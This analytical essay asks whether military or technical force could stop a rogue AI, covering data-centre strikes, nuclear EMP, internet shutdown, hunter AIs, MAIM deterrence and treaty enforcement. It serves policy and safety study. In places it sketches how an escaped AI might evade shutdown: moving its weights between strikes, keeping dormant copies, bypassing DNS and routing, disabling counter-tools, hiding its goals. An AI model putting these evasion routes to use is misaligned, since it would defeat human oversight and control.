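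Attackers may not know for weeks what they have destroyed. Yandex kept the three supercomputers it uses to train AI models in the data centres that Ukraine hit. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) quoted specialists who thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three seriously, and that replacing their chips could take years. Eleven days later, Yandex said all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has a commercial and patriotic interest in making this claim, but if it is true, drones can stop a data centre without harming its most valuable chips.

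Heavier non-nuclear weapons, such as ballistic missiles, can evidently put a data centre out of action. On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment of a data centre belonging to the Ukrainian company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations there, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

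### An AI in a few dozen large sites

An AI that runs in 30 large data centres is a harder target, mainly because people have to disable all the sites at nearly the same time. If they disable one on Monday and the next on Tuesday, the AI has a day to send its weights elsewhere.

If each of 30 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it rises to 74 per cent. Partial success would still help a lot. With one site left out of 30, the AI would have about 3 per cent of its compute, and by the growth equation it would do research at between 3 per cent (if λ is 1) and 18 per cent (if λ is 0.5) of its former pace. People could then attack the last site, but without the advantage of surprise.

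People would also need a complete list of targets. Data centres are hard to hide, as Chapple points out, but it is hard to tell from outside what is running in them. Amazon doesn't normally disclose how many it has. It groups them into 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones, and constantly moves work between buildings. Only the cloud companies could quickly identify which buildings held the AI, and they could stop it more cleanly than any air force by disconnecting the machines running it.

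If a company can't or won't do this, grid operators can cut the power. Thirty sites at 100 megawatts each use 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors, and grid operators occasionally disconnect that much load in an emergency. The sites might be in a dozen countries, but each government could cut the power on its own territory. Bombing a site in another country would be an act of war, even if the government had good reasons.

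Nuclear weapons would make this much worse. Thirty nuclear explosions in a dozen countries would look like the start of a world war, and the governments under attack might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) makes the same point about electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions. He writes that when authorities can identify specific targets, they would probably do better with something less destructive, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a whole region.

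The objection therefore mostly holds here too, if governments and companies have agreed beforehand how to act together. Otherwise, the slowest country determines how much time the AI has. People would also have to accept the side effects. The Yandex strikes interrupted payments and medical services because those ran in the same buildings as everything else, and a government that shuts 30 big sites should expect larger interruptions.

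### An AI spread around the world

Vermeer's paper covers the hardest case, an AI that has spread worldwide and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. He assumes it may be able to run without human maintenance, which no current AI can do. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options" without asking whether they would work, and he examined three of them: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a shutdown of the internet, and the use of another AI to fight the rogue AI.

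A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is a very short, powerful burst of radio-frequency energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Radiation from the bomb knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which makes them emit the pulse. The blast and heat do not reach the ground, so this is the form of "just nuke it" that might disable electronics over a wide area without flattening cities.

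The pulse has three parts. The first and fastest, called E1, does most of the damage to electronics. The second resembles lightning. The third is slow and can wreck long power lines and transformers. Vermeer concentrates on E1, whose standard peak strength is 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a one-centimetre wire picks up 500 volts, possibly enough to destroy the small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more. A bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the field stops growing above a certain explosive yield.

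Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, to 5,000 volts per metre, and the one-centimetre wire then picks up only 50 volts. Many large data centres are built this way, so the machines an attacker most wants to destroy may be among the better protected. Brick and concrete give less protection, but still a useful amount. Much modern equipment also has some protection against static electricity and power surges, though how much varies widely.

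Covering a large area with a strong pulse would also take many explosions. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half of the peak field. The field exceeds 75 per cent of the peak only within about 180 kilometres of the centre, an area of about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, and by the same arithmetic all of it would take 1,500. People would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long that would take. An AI that survived the first explosions could use the waits to prepare for the rest.

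### Vermeer's four conditions

Vermeer argues that a HEMP attack would be worthwhile only under four conditions. The pulse would have to damage the electronics the AI depends on, and there would have to be enough suitable weapons and missiles to deliver them. The attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed humanity's ability to keep fighting it, and other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire.

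He thinks there is probably no way to know the damage without setting off a real pulse. The nearest thing to a test was in July 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. That equipment contained almost no microchips, so the result is little guide to how a pulse would affect a data centre.

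The supply of weapons is less of an obstacle. The United States has kept roughly 1,700 warheads deployed in recent years, and 150 is less than a tenth of that, though Vermeer notes that the warheads and missiles would have to suit the task. Attackers could also use fewer warheads by targeting only places with many data centres. A single pulse would cover a region of Amazon's cloud, whose zones all lie within 100 kilometres of one another. But an AI that needs those places runs in a few dozen large sites, and people can cut the power to those without nuclear weapons.

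It would be harder to hurt the AI more than humanity. The slow part of the pulse could bring down power grids, and people need electricity for water, food and hospitals. An AI that depends on the same grid would lose power too. Today's AIs would probably be harmed more than people, who can survive for a while without electricity, because a data centre can't run without it. The AI in Vermeer's scenario might have shielded robots or stored copies, though, and people would then have crippled the computers and telephones they needed to fight it. An unplugged hard drive has no long cables to pick up the pulse, so an AI's inactive copies would be among the things most likely to survive.

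Russia or China would see American missiles exploding above their territory and electronics failing below. Unless Washington had explained its intentions and they believed it, this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions could hold, especially if the attack had to cover the whole world.

I find no good way around this conclusion for a scattered AI that can live without people.

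 The case is weaker against an AI that still needs human workers, but people could starve that AI of electricity more cheaply.

### Cutting off the internet

Shutting down the internet would at least spare the power grid. The aim would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it.

The first is to attack routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which constantly announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to do so. Automatic monitoring would also detect the change and might reverse it, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through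 smaller networks.

The domain name system looks like an easier target, but switching it off might hurt people more than the AI. The system, which Vermeer calls a "solution to a human problem", translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If all the root servers stopped, other computers would go on using stored answers for a while, and most lookups would fail after about a day. An AI can avoid these lookups by keeping its own list of numerical addresses.

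The remaining way is to disconnect the cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of intercontinental traffic, and more than 600 are active or planned. Networks exchange much of their traffic at over a thousand exchange points. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Disconnecting all the cables and exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links would remain.

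Even a partial shutdown would make copying much slower. If only links of 10 megabits a second survived, sending a 119-gigabyte model over one would take more than a day, and sending the largest models would take weeks. A page of instructions would still arrive in a fraction of a second. The AI would therefore struggle to send new copies abroad, but its existing copies could keep coordinating almost as before.

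A shutdown also leaves the AI on every machine it has already reached, because disconnecting a computer doesn't turn it off or erase its disk. A model split across machines in different homes would stop working, but a copy that fits on one machine would keep running. People would have to find and wipe the infected machines one by one, without the internet they rely on for payments, traffic control and much else. If they reconnected before finishing, the remaining copies could spread again. A shutdown is therefore useful mainly when people have another way to remove the AI and need time to use it.

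### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though still speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less to run on. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI.

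A worm released in August 2003, later named Welchia, worked somewhat like a hunter. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the harmful Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's fix. It also created so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including Air Canada's check-in system. Unlike Blaster, which was a fixed program, a rogue AI could study the hunter and change its own defences.

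People could give the hunter whole data centres, a large advantage over a scattered AI that has to make do with whatever machines it can steal or rent. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions people would place on the hunter to keep it under control. He also worries that a hunter with enough freedom to win might be impossible to control, in which case people would have replaced one rogue AI with another. Digital vermin would be simpler, but they would slow down the computers of every hospital and power company they entered. A built-in off switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first.

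Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to contain what they miss, and HEMP only as a last resort. The order matters because the tools need the same network as the rogue AI they are hunting. After a shutdown, they can't reach the machines they haven't yet searched.

### What the RAND paper leaves out

Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He left out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as isolating parts of a network or cutting power to particular data centres. After a brief look, he also set aside microwave weapons and strikes on power stations or computing sites, because they would be hard to use worldwide. He says the local and non-technical measures are probably critical to any overall strategy.

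This limits what we can learn from the paper about the objection. It gives good reasons to think that no government has a single measure that would remove a scattered AI. But 50 governments could together achieve worldwide reach if each searched its own data centres and cut off the infected ones. Vermeer concludes that countries would have to plan this before a crisis, since there would be no time to start negotiating during one.

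Whether non-technical measures work depends on what the AI wants. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, imagines an AI that runs away because it thinks designing its own successor is too risky, and proposes using kill switches as leverage over it. An AI that expects to lose most of its hardware in a fight might accept a deal that lets it keep running under supervision. But each side would have to trust the other's promises, and an AI that expected to be beyond human control in a month would have little reason to bargain sincerely.

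### Whether a scattered AI could still win

Force probably can't remove an AI that has spread worldwide, but an AI that leaves the large data centres loses much of its ability. With today's models, people who kept control of those data centres could use stronger AI to hunt it down over months or years. In that case, people would survive and keep control, as the objection claims, but not by nuking the AI.

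The AI might keep inactive copies elsewhere that could restart after an attack on the data centres. But the Yandex estimate suggests that replacing bombed equipment takes about half a year, and people could use that time to decide who may run large numbers of chips and to check what runs on them. They would have to keep up these checks for as long as any copy might exist, which could be decades, even after the danger seemed to have passed.

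The objection would fail if a model that ran on one household graphics card could do the work of a top researcher, because bombing data centres would then mostly destroy computers that people needed for their defence. It would also fail against an AI that had spent years making itself useful in hospitals, banks and armies, because its copies would be running in buildings that nobody was willing to shut down. Neither situation exists today, but both get closer as models become more efficient and companies hand their operations to AI.

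## Striking or threatening to strike before an escape

The natural way to repair the "just nuke it" reply is to act before the AI escapes, because force works best against an AI that people can find. Until then, the weights and the chips that run them sit in buildings that have known locations and use a lot of electricity. People could take weeks to decide, before the AI's first unsanctioned act, without giving it a head start. A threat might be enough, because a government that expects to lose a project anyway may prefer to stop it.

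Writers have proposed two ways to organise such strikes or threats. Rival states could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, or countries could sign a treaty that limits AI development and agree to enforce it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence between states comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They ask what a government would do if a rival were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, the government has a reason to wreck the project before it is finished. Since every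 government can work this out, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance.

They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme and add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

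The steps and examples below come from the plan. The last column is an inference about how each step would affect an AI that might later escape.

| Step | Examples | Likely effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | None, but it may show where the AI runs |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing weights | Slows it down, but theft creates another copy |
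| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking the systems of a data centre or power plant | Stops work until staff restore it from backups |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Removes computing capacity, perhaps for months |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Puts pressure on the government more than on the AI |

Stealing weights makes sense as a way to keep two countries level, but it is a terrible way to contain a dangerous AI because it puts the same AI in a second country's computers. The plan uses one set of tools for both aims, which conflict in this case.

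Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary, because hackers can do enough damage. Training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons, so a developer may not realise that somebody has interfered. A country could try to protect its project by building underground, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction or bribe someone who works there.

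They think the standoff needs careful management to stay stable. Each side has to know which steps the other might take, so that nobody mistakes a hack for the start of a war. Rivals also have to leave their projects vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections should distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers, and export controls should keep large numbers of chips away from leaders too reckless to deter. Finally, companies should build data centres far from cities, unlike the cluster in Loudoun County.

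### A treaty with force behind it

Yudkowsky proposed an international treaty to halt the development of leading AI models in TIME magazine in 2023. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted in *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He was calling for governments to use force under the treaty, not for private violence. He also accepted some risk of nuclear war, which he considered less bad than human extinction.

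In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, turn the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

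To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly half its top speed, together they would take a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the banned level.

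Better methods would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in nine days what would take them two years now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This is feasible only because so few people have the necessary skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands.

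The coalition would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, its members could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways, as countries have sometimes done to enforce arms control. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of AI with the wrong goals.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. There is also less time to carry out their plan than when they wrote it. The plan restricts training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models, and they say governments would have to control running models too once AI can substantially automate AI research. AI already does part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need to cover both.

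### What a rival can see from outside

Both plans depend on governments knowing what is happening in other countries' laboratories. Satellites can spot data centres and power lines, but not better algorithms. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points to DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. A government that watches only chips could miss the next such advance. It could also see a country stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

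AI progress is hard to measure even with a company's cooperation. METR's staff had access to internal data at Anthropic and could still only roughly estimate the speed-up there. A foreign spy agency would have to rely on stolen messages, some of which might be planted fakes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it, and that MAIM at least gives them a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM created the danger, but it leaves open what a government should do when its evidence is poor. MIRI also finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

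Inspections carry their own risk because they provide opportunities for spying as well as reassurance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

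Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could one day examine a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets. Daley is less optimistic, because better analysis also lets a rival infer more from what it is allowed to see. He considers a more modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but don't limit them. This would give each side some warning, though a country that expects a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

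### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that sabotage would clearly be justified once a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation entirely on its own. But companies approach this point gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this gradual progress with a missile launch, which is unmistakable and happens at a definite moment. At Anthropic, AI took over much more of the research over a few months in 2026, but no single day in that period would have given a rival an obvious reason to attack.

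MIRI adds that full automation is about the latest point at which anyone could react. If progress then took only days or weeks, it might be over before spies could finish their reports. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

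The comparison is weaker than it looks. A country can easily avoid crippling the American power grid because it has no need to do anything similar in peacetime. But an AI company improves its models every week to keep its customers, so it can't stay well away from a vague limit on AI research without giving up much of its business.

MIRI's solution is to set the threshold much earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as chip factories or large concentrations of chips. The draft treaty does this. Governments would then need to know less about what a model can do, but they would have to stop a lot of harmless work.

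### Whether sabotage would be enough

A successful attack may only delay a project. Developers save their work regularly and can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier version. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. MIRI also describes war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. There were only a few games, and the players could only guess how well real sabotage would work.

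In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that heavier weapons would solve this. He writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one training run would require hitting far fewer targets, but the developer could move the work elsewhere.

Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined country to disperse its computers or bury them. Scattered chips are poor for training, and a buried site takes years to build. But a country that fears an attack in 2030 can start digging now, and the digging may convince its rivals that they need to attack soon.

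In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if neither country interfered with the other, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both do it. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds to the model dangers that build up for both countries, such as the spread of AI to terrorists or AI with the wrong goals.

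Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can help even if it only slows a rival, who would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods to avoid further attacks. A delay would help against a rogue AI if people used the time to prepare. But sabotage could also increase the danger. If it holds back a careful company, a more careless one may take the lead, and a company that fears spies may hide its safety problems from everyone else as well.

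### The risk of starting a war

The country under attack might hit back. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that sabotage was too dangerous even if they feared American superintelligence, and a threat they were afraid to carry out wouldn't deter much.

Fear can also make an attack more likely. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side wants to attack first because it expects the other to attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds in his own essay that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence,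 which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unfair. They argue that a country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, that disrupting its project is self-defence, and that international norms will change as governments understand the stakes. The norms may well change, but they would have to do so before the crisis. A government that bombs a foreign data centre while most of the world still regards AI training as normal business will look like the aggressor.

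The case for attacking also depends on how much power a rival would gain. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Submarines and mobile launchers would still be hard to find, nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the victim could deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind doesn't face conquest and has much less reason to start a war. But his argument applies to an AI that a government controls. A rogue AI has no cities to lose, so the threat of nuclear retaliation would not restrain it as it restrains Washington or Beijing.

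### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative to stopping AI or winning the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to be able to withstand the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across a wide range of important tasks. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. If an attack on American AI would achieve little, and a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive, both sides have less reason to panic. Frelinger and Mueller take the idea from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

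Mazarr's own proposal is similar, with a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects and more intelligence work to detect problems early. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps, so no country will suddenly hold all the power. He may be right, but the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the steps could come quickly.

These strategies conflict with MAIM. In the Kreps volume, Mueller observes that a country can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain easy to disable, whereas the Rideout strategy would make the AI industry harder to disrupt.

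Spare power supplies, backup sites and hardened buildings protect a data centre from foreign missiles, but they also help a rogue AI inside it survive a shutdown. Designers could reduce this problem by giving the operator a simple on-site power switch that is not connected to the network. Even then, the Rideout strategy mainly protects countries from each other. If an AI escaped from an American company, a more resilient economy would help people endure the crisis, but somebody would still have to find the AI.

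### What early force does to the objection

Acting before the AI escapes largely solves the problem of finding it and makes nuclear weapons mostly unnecessary. It also lets regulators do much of the work that would otherwise fall to armies, since the American and Chinese governments can each order their own companies to stop. Force between countries matters only when a government refuses to stop a project or runs the project itself.

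The drawback is that people must act before the AI has done anything wrong. An AI that is hiding its goals looks like a successful product. A foreign government deciding whether to attack would see even less than the AI's developers do, so it would have to guess what the project might become.

The decision to attack depends heavily on that guess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war and halves the chance that the project ends in a permanent loss of human control. Leaders who consider the two outcomes equally bad should attack only if they put the chance of losing control without an attack above 4 per cent. If they think losing control is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, while LeCun dismisses the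 danger altogether. Two governments with the same intelligence could therefore reach opposite decisions, both defensible.
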